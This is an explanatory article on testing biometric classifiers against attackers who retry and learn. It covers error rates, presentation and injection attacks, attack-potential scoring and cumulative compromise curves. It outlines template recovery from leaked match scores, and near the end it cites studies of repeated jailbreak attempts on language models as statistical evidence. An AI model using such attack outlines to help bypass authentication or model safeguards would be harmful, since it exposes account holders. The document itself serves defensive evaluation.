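# Testing Biometric Classifiers Against Attackers Who Retry and Learn

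## What a biometric classifier decides, and why its error rates do not cover a persistent attacker

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, iris, voice or way of walking. A biometric classifier is the component that decides whether a new sample comes from a particular person. Phones use one to unlock and to approve payments, and remote identity services use one to check that a selfie shows the same person as a passport photo. Verification compares the sample with the record of the one person the user claims to be, whereas identification searches a whole database for a match. An attacker trying to log in as someone else is attacking verification, and the target is the account, meaning one enrolled person's stored reference.

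Makers and test laboratories describe these classifiers by their error rates. These rates usually come from tests in which nobody tries to deceive the system, or in which a tester presents a fixed set of fakes a fixed number of times. A real attacker can come back after a failure and try something different.

### One login, from sensor to decision

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the field's main standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) divides every biometric system into the same few stages. A sensor captures a sample. Signal processing cleans the sample, locates the face or finger in it, and extracts features, which are measurements that differ between people but stay stable for one person. The features usually form a list of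 numbers called a feature vector. At enrolment, the system stores the features as a template. At login, it compares the fresh features with the template and computes a similarity score. A final stage checks the score against a threshold to make a decision.

Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones, works this way, with some extra steps. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the camera looks for a face when the owner wakes the phone, and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects and reads thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. The phone digitally signs these data and sends them to a protected processor, which converts them into a mathematical representation and compares it with the one stored at enrolment. If the two are close enough, the phone unlocks.

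Fake detection, which the standards call presentation attack detection, runs alongside the matching. It is a separate classifier, and a login has to pass both. A stranger's live face should pass the fake detector but fail the match, while a good photograph of the owner may match very well but fail the fake detector. Apple uses neural networks for both jobs. The camera also shuffles the order of its images and depth maps and projects a device-specific pattern, which makes it harder to pass off a replayed recording as a live face. Like the matcher, the fake detector can make two kinds of error. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), it will sometimes flag honest users as attackers and sometimes let attacks through.

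### Thresholds, attempts and transactions

Two samples from one person are never identical, so the threshold has to leave some slack, and the slack lets some strangers in. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 comparisons between different people and 1,000 comparisons between samples of the same person, on a matcher that scores from 0 to 100. These invented figures are typical of the pattern:

| Threshold | Different people, wrongly called a match | Same person, wrongly called a non-match |
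| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 500 (0.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 70 | 50 (0.05%) | 30 (3%) |
| 80 | 5 (0.005%) | 80 (8%) |

The middle column gives the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly calls a match. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 cuts the FMR a hundredfold but makes the matcher reject the rightful person eight times as often. An FMR therefore means little without the threshold and the rate of wrongful rejections at that threshold. The US standards agency NIST suggests that a phone might reasonably use a threshold that lets a random person in once in 10,000 attempts.

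The FMR is measured over single comparisons, but a person logging in may get several before the system accepts or rejects them. Each comparison is an attempt, and a transaction is one or more attempts ending in a single accept or reject. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, gives everyday examples of transactions with several attempts. The device may prompt the user to try again because a finger is wet, prompt them to move out of the dark, or capture a series of images before deciding. At the transaction level, the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions by people making no effort to deceive that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share by the rightful person that it wrongly rejects.

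At a threshold of 70, the matcher in the table has an FMR of 0.05%. If the product allows three attempts per transaction, the FAR can reach 0.15% with the same matcher. The distinction between attempts and transactions matters even more when counting an attacker's tries. The FIDO Alliance mentions a device that might permit five transactions before requiring a PIN or other fallback. At three attempts each, that is fifteen comparisons. A report that an attacker "had five tries" could therefore mean five comparisons or fifteen, so every study has to specify whether a try is an attempt or a transaction.

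People outside the standards use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* reports that the vocabulary of access control still clashes with that of the wider field, and that a new edition of the ISO vocabulary is due in 2027. It helps to check how each document defines "false acceptance" before comparing their figures.

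### What the false accept rate measures

A laboratory's FAR measures something very different from an attack. Under the FIDO Alliance's procedure, volunteers enrol and then log in as themselves, and the laboratory stores those logins. It then compares one person's stored login with another person's template and counts how often the software accepts. The "impostors" in this test never meant to impersonate anyone, did not choose a victim, and were not present when the comparison took place.

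A note to the rulebook's FAR requirement warns that the metric "does not provide any information on how the TOE would behave" under a dedicated attack (TOE, or target of evaluation, is the product being tested). ISO/IEC (2022), in its biometrics vocabulary, drops the old name "impostor trials" for comparisons between different people, because such comparisons do not accurately model a working system faced with impostors. The ISO/IEC performance-testing standard does not cover people who deliberately try to subvert the system. The Google security engineer Mohan (2018) wrote in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that FAR and FRR do a great job on random inputs but give little information about resilience, because neither has an active attacker in its threat model.

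Published odds for consumer devices should be read the same way. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone below 1 in 1 million for Face ID and below 1 in 50,000 for the fingerprint reader Touch ID. The Touch ID odds rise to as much as 1 in 10,000 with five enrolled fingerprints, which is about what five separate chances to match would produce. The odds are also worse for twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13. So the published figure already doesn't apply to a lookalike brother who picks up the phone, even if he has no equipment or plan.

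An attacker differs from the volunteers in a FAR test in effort, repetition and learning.

Of these, standards bodies have done most to measure effort. In a presentation attack, the attacker presents the sensor with a fake or an imitation, such as a photo, mask, mould or recording. The presentation attack standards do not cover tampering with the sensor or the data link behind it. Testers group fakes into attack species. All the fakes in a species are made by the same production method and differ only in whose biometric they copy. For a complete system, with both a fake detector and a matcher, the main measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of presentation attack transactions that the system accepts, calculated separately for each species. Android has its own version, the spoof acceptance rate (SAR). When Mohan described it, under the name spoof accept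 rate, it covered replayed recordings and pictures of the owner, and a separate rate covered people mimicking the owner's voice or looks.

An IAPAR is a much better guide to security than a FAR, but it applies only to the species the laboratory tested. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) points out that small changes in the age, thickness, moisture or mixture of known materials would be enough to define tens of thousands of fingerprint species, which is too many for anyone to test.

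Neither rate accounts for repeated attempts, because both are calculated per transaction. Suppose an attacker tries the same kind of fake twenty times on each of twenty accounts, and the system accepts 20 of the 400 transactions. The attacker may have broken into all twenty accounts, with one success on each, or into only one, perhaps because its owner's face is unusually easy to copy. The accept rate is 5% in both cases, though a bank would regard them as very different results.

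Learning is harder to account for because it changes what the attacker does from one try to the next. ISO/IEC comes close to addressing this when it says that different testers may get different rates with the same species, and that training to find the right material and manner of presentation could raise the rate. If testers improve with practice, attackers presumably do too, and a rate measured with a tester's first fakes may be well below the rate the same tester would reach a month later.

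### Two systems and ten species of fake

The same standard gives an example of how an attacker's search can change which system is better. A laboratory tests two systems with ten attack species, presenting each species 100 times. System 1 detects 90% of the attacks overall, catching every attack from nine species and missing every attack from the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. Despite System 1's higher overall rate, ISO/IEC ranks it worse for a security analysis, because anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. If attackers can be kept from using that species, the ranking reverses, because System 1 detects all the remaining attacks and System 2 still misses 15%.

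We can find where the reversal happens by counting tries. We assume that every undetected fake also matches the template, and that each fake shown to System 2 has an independent 15% chance of getting through. The attacker does not initially know which species is the weak one.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success, System 1 | Chance of success, System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try, species picked at random | 10% | 15% |
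| Ten tries with one species picked at random | 10% | 80% |
| Ten tries, using each species once | 100% | 80% |
| One try on a second account, after finding the weak species | 100% | 15% |

An attacker who sticks with one fake does far worse against System 1 than against System 2. Nine times out of ten, the chosen species is one that System 1 always catches, so repeating it never works, whereas System 2 eventually accepts the fake. An attacker who works through the list instead is certain to reach the one species that System 1 misses. By the seventh try, System 1 is the less secure of the two, with a 70% chance that the attacker has broken in, against 68% for System 2. If the device locks after five failures, System 1 still looks slightly safer on the first account, at 50% against 56%. This offers little protection, because the attacker can continue down the list against someone else's account,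 or buy the same model and search at home.

The figures in the System 2 column depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and the example does not specify how the missed 15% arises. If System 2 always misses the same 15% of fakes, perhaps because some copies came out better than others, then presenting a failed fake again never succeeds, and the 80% in the second row drops to 15%. Two systems with identical detection rates for every species can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying.

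ISO/IEC's partial remedy is to report the accept rate of the most successful species that an attacker of given skill and resources could use. By that measure System 1 scores 100% and System 2 scores 15%, which correctly ranks System 1 as weaker against an attacker who already knows the weak point. But the measure ignores how many tries it takes to find the weak point. A weakness that takes ten tries to find gets the same score as one that takes ten thousand, although a lockout would help little against the first and a lot against the second.

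The rows of the table also separate two kinds of attacker. A retrying attacker makes repeated tries but does not use the results to change the next one. Examples are someone who presents the same mask ten times and someone who goes through ten masks in a fixed order, stopping when one works. An adaptive attacker chooses each try based on the results of earlier ones. A simple form of adaptation is to take the species that worked on one account straight to the next. A finer form is to keep adjusting a single fake in whichever direction seems to help. How fast that goes depends on the feedback, meaning whatever the attacker learns from a try. A similarity score shows whether the last change was an improvement, while a yes or no reveals much less. A phone always reveals a yes or no, since it either unlocks or stays locked, and error messages and response times can leak more.

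For both kinds of attacker, the test result should show how many accounts are broken and after how many tries. The cumulative compromise curve does this by plotting the share of attacked accounts broken at least once within k tries, against k. For an attacker working through the ten species, the curve for System 1 starts below the curve for System 2 and crosses it at the seventh try, so which system is safer depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

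## Specifying the attacker and what counts as a break

Before the first try, the tester should write down where the attacker enters the system, what feedback the attacker gets after each failure, what the attacker knows beforehand, whose account is targeted, and what counts as success. A count of tries means little without these details. Each choice can change the result, and a tester who makes them afterwards can pick whichever version looks best.

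### Where the attack enters

In a 2013 report for BEAT, an EU-funded project on biometric testing, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues identify ten places where an attacker can interfere with a verification system (*Description of Metrics for the Evaluation of Vulnerabilities to Indirect Attacks*, D4.6). One is the sensor. The other nine are behind it, in the software modules, the links between them and the template database. An attacker who can overwrite the final decision doesn't need a second try, so tests of repeated tries mostly concern three of the ten places.

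A presentation attack takes place at the sensor. The attacker needs no knowledge of the system's internals but has to carry out each attempt physically.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the captured sample with another one after it leaves the sensor and before the system extracts features. According to the working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the attacker either feeds data through something that passes for a real camera or replaces genuine data on its way from the camera. Both methods require partial control of the device, which an attacker has in a remote identity check because users supply their own phone or computer. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from experts at the European Association for Biometrics that injection is also easier to repeat in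 bulk. Europe has had a specification for testing injection since 2024, and the ISO/IEC standard is due in 2027.

An attacker who targets the matcher submits feature vectors directly instead of an image, so a detector that checks images for fakes cannot catch the attack. The attacker needs to know the template format, which companies rarely share, and usually needs physical access to the hardware.

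### What comes back after each try

Because a similarity score gives an attacker much more guidance than a yes or no, some designers round it. If the score moves in steps of 1 instead of 0.1, most small improvements to the attacker's sample leave it unchanged.

A login has to pass both a matcher and a fake detector, so the specification should list what the attacker learns from each. An attacker who is told that the face does not match may learn that the fake got past the detector, while one who is told only to "try again" can't tell which check rejected the attempt. The ISO/IEC draft requires laboratories to report what output the injection detector makes available.

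Some feedback is unintentional. Galbally and colleagues point out that attackers can often measure how long a comparison takes or how much power it draws, and that designers find these harder to disguise than a score. A specification that limits feedback to accept or reject should therefore also include whether the attacker can time comparisons or measure power with laboratory instruments.

The description of the attacker also needs to include when the feedback arrives, since "the attacker sees the score" could mean after every try or only after an acceptance. *Exploit the Leak* (Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified mathematical matcher that counts the positions where two templates differ and accepts if there are few enough. If this count leaks after every try, the attacker can correct the template one position at a time. If it leaks only after an acceptance,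 the attacker must first find an acceptable template by exhaustive search, which takes far more tries than the rest of the attack.

### What the attacker has, and whom the attacker wants

D4.6 grades knowledge of the system by who normally holds it. Public information is on the web, restricted information is shared with customers under a confidentiality agreement, confidential information stays inside the developer's organisation, and critical information is limited to a few people there. A separate grade, availability, covers whether the attacker can get a copy of the system. Software that anyone can install is public, a cash machine with a fingerprint reader is restricted because it is hard to take home, and the entry system of a secure site is private.

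How much of an attacker's work on a copy of the system carries over to the target depends on how similar the two are, so the specification should give the software version and settings of both.

A specification of the attacker should state separately what biometric material the attacker has from the victim. Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), guidance for the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, assumes that the attacker already has the victim's fingerprint and ignores the effort of getting it. The ISO/IEC draft rates that effort. It treats a face or voice as easy to collect, since people post both online, and an iris image as difficult to collect if it needs the victim's full cooperation.

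An attacker may want one named person's account or may settle for anyone's. The Common Criteria guidance compares biometric attacks with guessing a four-digit PIN. One random guess has a 0.01% chance of opening a named person's account. An attacker who makes one guess at each of 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of opening at least one. Per-account lockouts never trigger, because no account records more than one failure.

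The same choice arises in systems that search a database. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) counts an impostor as successful if the system returns the targeted person or, depending on the use, if it returns anyone. In a test with named targets, the tester should draw the accounts in advance and keep the hard-to-open ones in the denominator. If the attacker may take any account, giving up on a hard-to-open one is part of the attack, and the tester should also report how often a whole campaign opens at least one account.

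### Finding an attack and using it

D4.6 splits an attack into two phases, identification and exploitation. In identification, the attacker creates the attack, builds any equipment it needs, and shows that it works against the system. This phase may end in a script with step-by-step instructions. In exploitation, the attacker, or someone else with less skill, uses that script on a particular instance of the system. The ISO/IEC draft calls the first phase "discovery" to avoid confusion with biometric identification, which means searching a database for a match.

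Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) explain in a companion BEAT report, *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, that the two phases are split because an attack may take long research to find but very little effort to repeat once someone has published it. Under D4.6, the evaluator decides whether a given test needs the distinction. A test of an attacker who retries and learns nearly always does, because practice tries on the attacker's own copy take time and money only once, while live tries against the target account run into lockouts and may raise an alarm with each new victim.

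Suppose a tester makes 400 practice tries to find a mask that works, then makes two live tries on each of ten phones and unlocks eight. A lockout after five failures would not stop this attack, because no phone received more than two live tries. Attacking another ten phones would take only 20 more tries. Reporting the result as 420 tries for eight phones, or about 52 per phone, would wrongly suggest that the lockout stops the attack and that another ten phones would take another 420 tries.

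An adaptive attacker also learns from live failures, which blurs the line between the phases. The simplest rule is to classify each try by whether it is made against the target account. If it is, it counts as live even if the attacker meant it as an experiment, because it still uses up part of that account's allowance.

### Rating the effort

Evaluators also need to express how capable an attacker must be. D4.6 rates seven factors. Common Criteria uses five similar ones, assigns points to each, and adds up the points to get an attack potential, which measures the effort the attack requires.

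| Factor | Levels in BEAT's D4.6 | Points in the Common Criteria guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the system | Public, restricted, confidential, critical | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Availability of a copy: public, restricted, private | Window of opportunity: unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Skill | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 3, 6, 8 |
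| Time | Under a day, under a week, over a week | From 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) |
| Equipment | Standard, specialised, multiple specialised | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |
| Success rate | Low, medium or high danger | No points |
| Efficiency | Slow, medium, fast, very fast | No points |

The fingerprint guidance scores identification and exploitation separately and adds the two scores. An attack that totals below 20 points has Basic potential, 20 to 27 is Enhanced-Basic, 28 to 34 is Moderate, 35 to 42 is High, and anything above that is beyond High. If an attack in one band succeeds against a product, the product can be claimed to resist, at most, attackers from the band below.

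In one worked example, an attacker feeds a large collection of fingerprint images into a system with a false accept rate of 0.1%. At three seconds per attempt, the expected 1,000 attempts take about an hour. The attack scores 14 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, a total of 24. The evaluators then add a one-hour lockout after every three failures and assume that the attacker can reach the device only a third of the time. The matcher's accuracy is unchanged, but the attack now takes 39 days and exploitation rises to 17 points. The new total of 31 moves the attack from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate.

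Much of this scoring is subjective, as Galbally and colleagues acknowledge of their own ratings. Only success rate (how many accounts the attack breaks into) and efficiency (how many comparisons that takes) come directly from the test log. Evaluators have to use their judgement to rate knowledge, availability, skill and equipment. Time is also partly a judgement, because a laboratory can time its own work but must estimate how long an outsider would need. In another of the Common Criteria examples, the evaluators assume that rounding the score makes an attack 100 times slower.

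Two evaluators can also describe the same attack differently. For example, one may assume a layman who needs weeks and the other a skilled attacker who needs a day. Tekampe and colleagues recommend rating every plausible combination and keeping the lowest total, since attackers choose the easiest method.

Adding the phases together also hides how much of a product's apparent resistance could be lost if an attack is published. Under the guidance, an attack that rebuilds a fingerprint from a stolen template scores 25 points, all from identification and mainly for writing the reconstruction software. If someone releases that software, most of the points disappear. According to the guidance, its ratings depend on the attack being unpublished. Reporting the two subtotals separately would show how much of the score is at risk.

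### What counts as a break

An attack potential does not show how many accounts an attacker compromises. Under the Common Criteria guidance, one demonstrated break can be enough to fail a product, whatever the success rate. The ISO/IEC draft requires slightly more, treating one bypass as the discovery of a vulnerability and at least one repetition as its exploitation. These rules help determine whether a product has a weakness, but a cumulative compromise curve needs a rule for identifying the try on which each account was compromised.

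**First acceptance** is the first live try that the complete system accepts. Passing the fake detector alone does not count, nor does a high match score alone. Some remote identity services have a staff member review each automated result within 72 hours, so acceptance by the software is not yet acceptance by the service.

**Repeated acceptance** requires the attack to work again on the same account. The rule should specify a number, such as one more success within the next three tries. Requiring an unbroken run of successes would be too strict because the system sometimes rejects even the rightful person.

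**Template recovery** means that the attacker has reconstructed the stored template, either exactly or to within a stated tolerance. This can happen even if the matcher never accepts an attempt. In an example from Durbet and colleagues, the template is the list 0, 1, 3, 2, 2, each entry lies between 0 and 3, and the matcher leaks which positions are wrong. Suppose it accepts up to two errors. The attacker submits all 0s, then all 1s, then all 2s, and the matcher rejects every one. From the leaks, the attacker now knows four of the five entries, and the remaining one can only be 3.

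The choice of which event counts as a break can change a test's result considerably. In this invented log, a tester makes 100 live tries on each of five accounts at a service that returns a match score. Repeated acceptance means a second success within three tries of the first. Each number is the try on which the event occurred.

| Account | First acceptance | Repeated acceptance | Template recovery |
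| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Never |
| 2 | 40 | Never | Never |
| 3 | Never | Never | 80 |
| 4 | 65 | 67 | 90 |
| 5 | Never | Never | Never |
| Broken within 50 tries | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Broken within 100 tries | 60% | 40% | 40% |

On account 3, the fake-image detector rejected every image, but the attacker still recovered the template from the match scores. Repeated acceptance and template recovery each occurred on 40% of accounts by the end of the test, but only account 4 had both. A tester who stopped at the first acceptance on each account would have missed the repeated acceptances and the template recovery on account 4, so the choice of break event also determines how long the test has to run.

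Counting the first acceptance as a break suits a system where one success does the damage, such as a bank that opens an account after a single identity check. Requiring repeated acceptance suits a system the attacker has to keep getting past, such as a door. Template recovery matters most where the attacker could use the template on other systems, since the victim cannot change their face.

### Two completed specifications

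Galbally and colleagues treat a system and its threshold setting as a pair and call for a new assessment if either changes. The specifications below, for two imaginary products, therefore start with the product's version and settings.

| | Phone face unlock | Remote identity check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | One phone model, one software release, factory settings | One release of a web service that compares a selfie video with the photo on an identity document; staff review low scores |
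| Point of entry | Sensor only; the attacker does not modify the phone | Data stream behind the camera, on the attacker's own computer |
| Feedback | Unlocked or still locked, on-screen messages, delays noticeable without instruments | Accepted or rejected, the message shown to the user, time until the answer; no score |
| Knowledge | Public | Public |
| Copy | Same model and release, bought in a shop | None, because the decision software runs on the provider's server |
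| Material on the victim | Photos and videos taken without the owner's help | Portraits found online and an image of the document |
| Target | One named owner per test, drawn in advance | Anyone on a fixed list of 200 people |
| One live try | One transaction on the owner's phone | One complete identity check in the victim's name |
| Practice | Every presentation to the bought phone, counted separately | No practice tries; rehearsals on the live service under the attacker's own name, counted separately |
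| Break event | First transaction that unlocks the phone | First check that the service confirms, after any staff review |

For the remote check, the photo on the document takes the place of the stored template, so each person on the list counts as one account. The service hides its scores, but an answer that takes hours instead of seconds suggests that the score was low enough for the case to go to a reviewer. If the provider returned every answer after the same delay, the attacker would lose that clue, and the tester would have to change the feedback entry and run the test again.

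## Drawing the cumulative compromise curve

After specifying the attacker and the break event, the tester records the try on which each account broke, or that it was still unbroken when the tries ran out. The cumulative compromise curve plots C(k), the share of accounts broken within k tries. The curve never falls, because a broken account stays in the count.

In an invented test, an attacker gets ten live tries at each of 20 accounts and stops attacking an account after getting into it. The attacker gets into two accounts on the first try, one on the second, one on the fourth and two on the seventh, and fails all ten tries on each of the other 14.

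| Try k | Accounts unbroken before it | Breaks on this try | Conditional break rate | C(k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 5.6% | 15% |
| 3 | 17 | 0 | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 8 to 10 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

The conditional break rate is the number of accounts broken on a try divided by the number still unbroken before it, whereas C(k) is the total broken by try k divided by all 20 accounts. Either column can be calculated from the other. An account survives seven tries only if it survives each one, so the share still unbroken is 18/20 × 17/18 × 16/17 × 14/16 (omitting tries with no breaks). This equals 14/20, or 70%, so C(7) is 30%.

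The attacker made 22 tries on the six accounts they broke into and 140 on the other 14. Six successes in 162 tries is an accept rate of just under 4%, although the attacker broke into 30% of the accounts.

### If every try carried the same risk

It is tempting to test each account once and calculate the rest. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

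C(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The first try broke 10% of accounts. With p set to 10%, the formula predicts that ten tries will break 65% of accounts, but in the test they broke 30%.

The formula works only if all accounts are alike and a failed try leaves the chance of success on the next one unchanged. An attacker who holds up the same photograph twice in the same light gets nearly the same score, so the second try adds very little to the chance of success. If the attacker has ten different masks, the chance depends on which mask comes next. The 80% figure for System 2 in the earlier example with ten attack species came from this formula.

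Accounts also differ in how easy they are to break into. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) summarises Doddington and colleagues' classification of users, which biometrics researchers call a "zoo". Sheep match themselves well and other people poorly, goats are hard to match, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. An attacker's first few tries will mostly break into lambs' accounts.

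Watson, Johnstone and Driscoll (1987), in *Measuring Verification Device Error Rates*, observed that error rates differ from one identity to another, but argued that most security applications need only the average. The average is enough for a single try, because C(1) is the average of p over all accounts, but C(10) also depends on how p is spread around that average.

### Letting the risk differ between accounts

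A more realistic model gives each account its own p, fixed across tries. The spread of p across accounts usually follows a beta distribution in such models. This distribution runs from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, a and b, with an average of a/(a + b). When a and b are large, nearly all accounts have a p close to the average. When both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with many accounts near 0, others near 1 and few in between.

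The density of the distribution at p is p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b). Here B(a, b), the beta function, is the area under p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. An account with a given p survives k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. To find the share of all accounts that survive, we multiply this by the density and integrate over p. The multiplication only raises the power of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another beta function, B(a, b + k). Hence

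C(k) = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

No special software is needed, because the ratio equals a product of k simple fractions:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The average chance of success per try is 7% in every row below, so a test with one try per account would not distinguish between the rows.

| How p varies between accounts | C(1) | C(10) | C(100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
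| Not at all | 7% | 52% | 99.9% |
| Slightly (a = 7, b = 93) | 7% | 50% | 99% |
| Moderately (a = 0.7, b = 9.3) | 7% | 40% | 82% |
| Greatly (a = 0.07, b = 0.93) | 7% | 19% | 31% |
| Totally: 7% of accounts always break, the rest never do | 7% | 7% | 7% |

With a = 0.07 and b = 0.93, about 5% of accounts break on more than half of all tries, while about 61% break on fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the easy accounts fall immediately, so later tries are made against accounts that hardly ever break. For a given average p, C(k) beyond the first try is highest when all accounts are alike. A prediction from the first try that ignores differences between accounts will therefore overstate C(k) for later tries, as long as each account's p stays fixed.

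The model also gives the conditional break rate, which is the chance that an account that has held so far will break on the next try. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies the model to language models making repeated attempts at mathematics problems. It uses the standard rule for updating a beta distribution, which adds the successes to a and the failures to b. An account that has held for k − 1 tries therefore has an average chance of a/(a + b + k − 1) of breaking on the next. With a = 0.07 and b = 0.93, this is 7% divided by k, so the rate is 7% on the first try, 3.5% on the second and 0.7% on the tenth. The rate falls because the easily broken accounts drop out of the calculation, not because any account becomes harder to break.

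Several fields have used the same mathematics. *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1962 study of plant populations and a 1964 study of how many menstrual cycles women go through before conceiving. In biometrics, Atkinson and Schuckers simulated data from a related beta model in *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates* (2004), because one person's results tend to resemble each other.

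Some of the best evidence that differences between targets shape the curve comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to give a harmful answer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attacks using 159 harmful prompts. For each individual prompt, success grew with the number of tries as the constant-risk formula predicts. Averaged over all the prompts, it grew far more slowly on most of the models, because a few prompts had very low chances of success and took many tries to work. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose curve rose much faster because it had no very hard prompts, and every prompt worked within the permitted number of tries.

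Ranking attacks by C(1) can therefore mislead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaking methods on one model. The method that did worse with one try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth try.

### Going beyond the last try

A tester who stopped at ten tries may want to estimate what share of accounts would be compromised after a hundred. Three models of the 20-account test give very different estimates. The beta parameters are hand-picked to match the observed 10% at one try and roughly 30% at ten.

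| | C(1) | C(4) | C(7) | C(10) | C(100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | Not tested |
| Constant risk of 10% | 10% | 34% | 52% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Constant risk of 6 in 162 | 4% | 14% | 23% | 31% | 98% |
| Beta, a = 0.15 and b = 1.35 | 10% | 22% | 27% | 31% | 50% |

The last two models agree at ten tries but differ by 48 percentage points at a hundred. If the 14 surviving accounts can't be broken at all, the true compromise rate at a hundred tries is 30%. The early tries seem to favour the beta model, since two accounts broke on the first try and a constant risk of 6 in 162 per try predicts fewer than one. But a constant risk would still produce two or more first-try breaks about one time in six, so 20 accounts are too few to choose between the models.

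Extrapolation can work with more data. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, fitted the beta model to seven years of subscription renewals in two groups of customers and used it to predict how many would remain after twelve years. Its predictions were 2% and 4% too high, while those from an exponential curve, which constant risk would produce, were 54% and 30% too low. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the jailbreak success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for their baseline.

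The tester fits the model by finding the a and b that make the observed results most likely. The first break on each account is enough for this, but continuing to attack broken accounts gives better information about p. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 159 targets, estimates based on the number of successes at each target improved greatly between five and ten tries, and were almost as good with 50 tries as with 1,000. Using later successes this way only makes sense for an attacker who doesn't learn, because the model assumes that p is the same on the fiftieth try as on the first.

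The estimates are weakest for the accounts that matter most at high k. Ten tries are too few to distinguish an account that breaks once in a thousand tries from one that never breaks. A standard beta distribution also allows for accounts with p near 1, which may not exist. Schaeffer and colleagues found that p reached only about 0.01 or 0.1 in most of their data, so they had to add a parameter for the maximum. A tester who extrapolates should mark the predicted part of the curve and name the model that produced it.

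### Why a falling break rate can hide learning

The conditional break rate can fall even as the attacker improves, because the easy accounts tend to break first and leave the harder ones. The table shows an invented test of 100 accounts, 20 easy and 80 hard, in which the attacker's chance against both kinds rises with every try. Its numbers are expected values, so they include fractions of accounts.

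| Try | Chance against an easy account | Chance against a hard account | Easy accounts left before it | Hard accounts left before it | Conditional break rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 20 | 80 | 10.8% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 10 | 79.2 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 4 | 77.6 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% | 1.2 | 75.3 | 5.2% |

By the fourth try, the attacker is four times as effective against a hard account as on the first, yet the conditional break rate has halved. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the attacker had learned nothing or that the system had become more resistant.

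Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example from oil exploration. Over a century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling. Geologists may well have been getting better at their jobs, but the biggest and easiest fields tended to be found first.

Fader and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the two groups of subscribers. The share of remaining customers who left fell from 14.5% in the second year to 3.7% in the twelfth. To separate the two effects, they replaced k in the beta formula with k^c:

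C(k) = 1 − B(a, b + k^c) / B(a, b)

If c is 1, this is the ordinary beta model. Each individual's risk rises over time if c is above 1 and falls if c is below 1. Using only the first four renewals, they estimated c at 1.584. At that value, a customer with a 10% chance of leaving in the first year would have a 19% chance in the second and 25% in the third. When they fitted a model that treated all customers as alike, c came out at 0.91, which made the rising risk look like a falling one.

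A tester can check for learning most reliably by also running an attacker who does not learn against comparable accounts and measuring the gap between the two curves. The tester could instead fit the formula above and treat c above 1 as a sign that the attacker improves. But that result depends on assuming the right spread of p, and six breaks on 20 accounts are far too few to estimate three parameters.

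A rising rate doesn't prove learning either. In the 20-account test, the highest conditional break rate was 12.5%, on the seventh try. The attacker might have learned something by then, the seventh mask in a fixed sequence might have been the best one, or the result might have been luck. System 1 in the earlier example has one weak species, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list. Its conditional break rate rises from 10% on the first try to 11% on the second and 100% on the tenth only because the attacker is running out of species that don't work.

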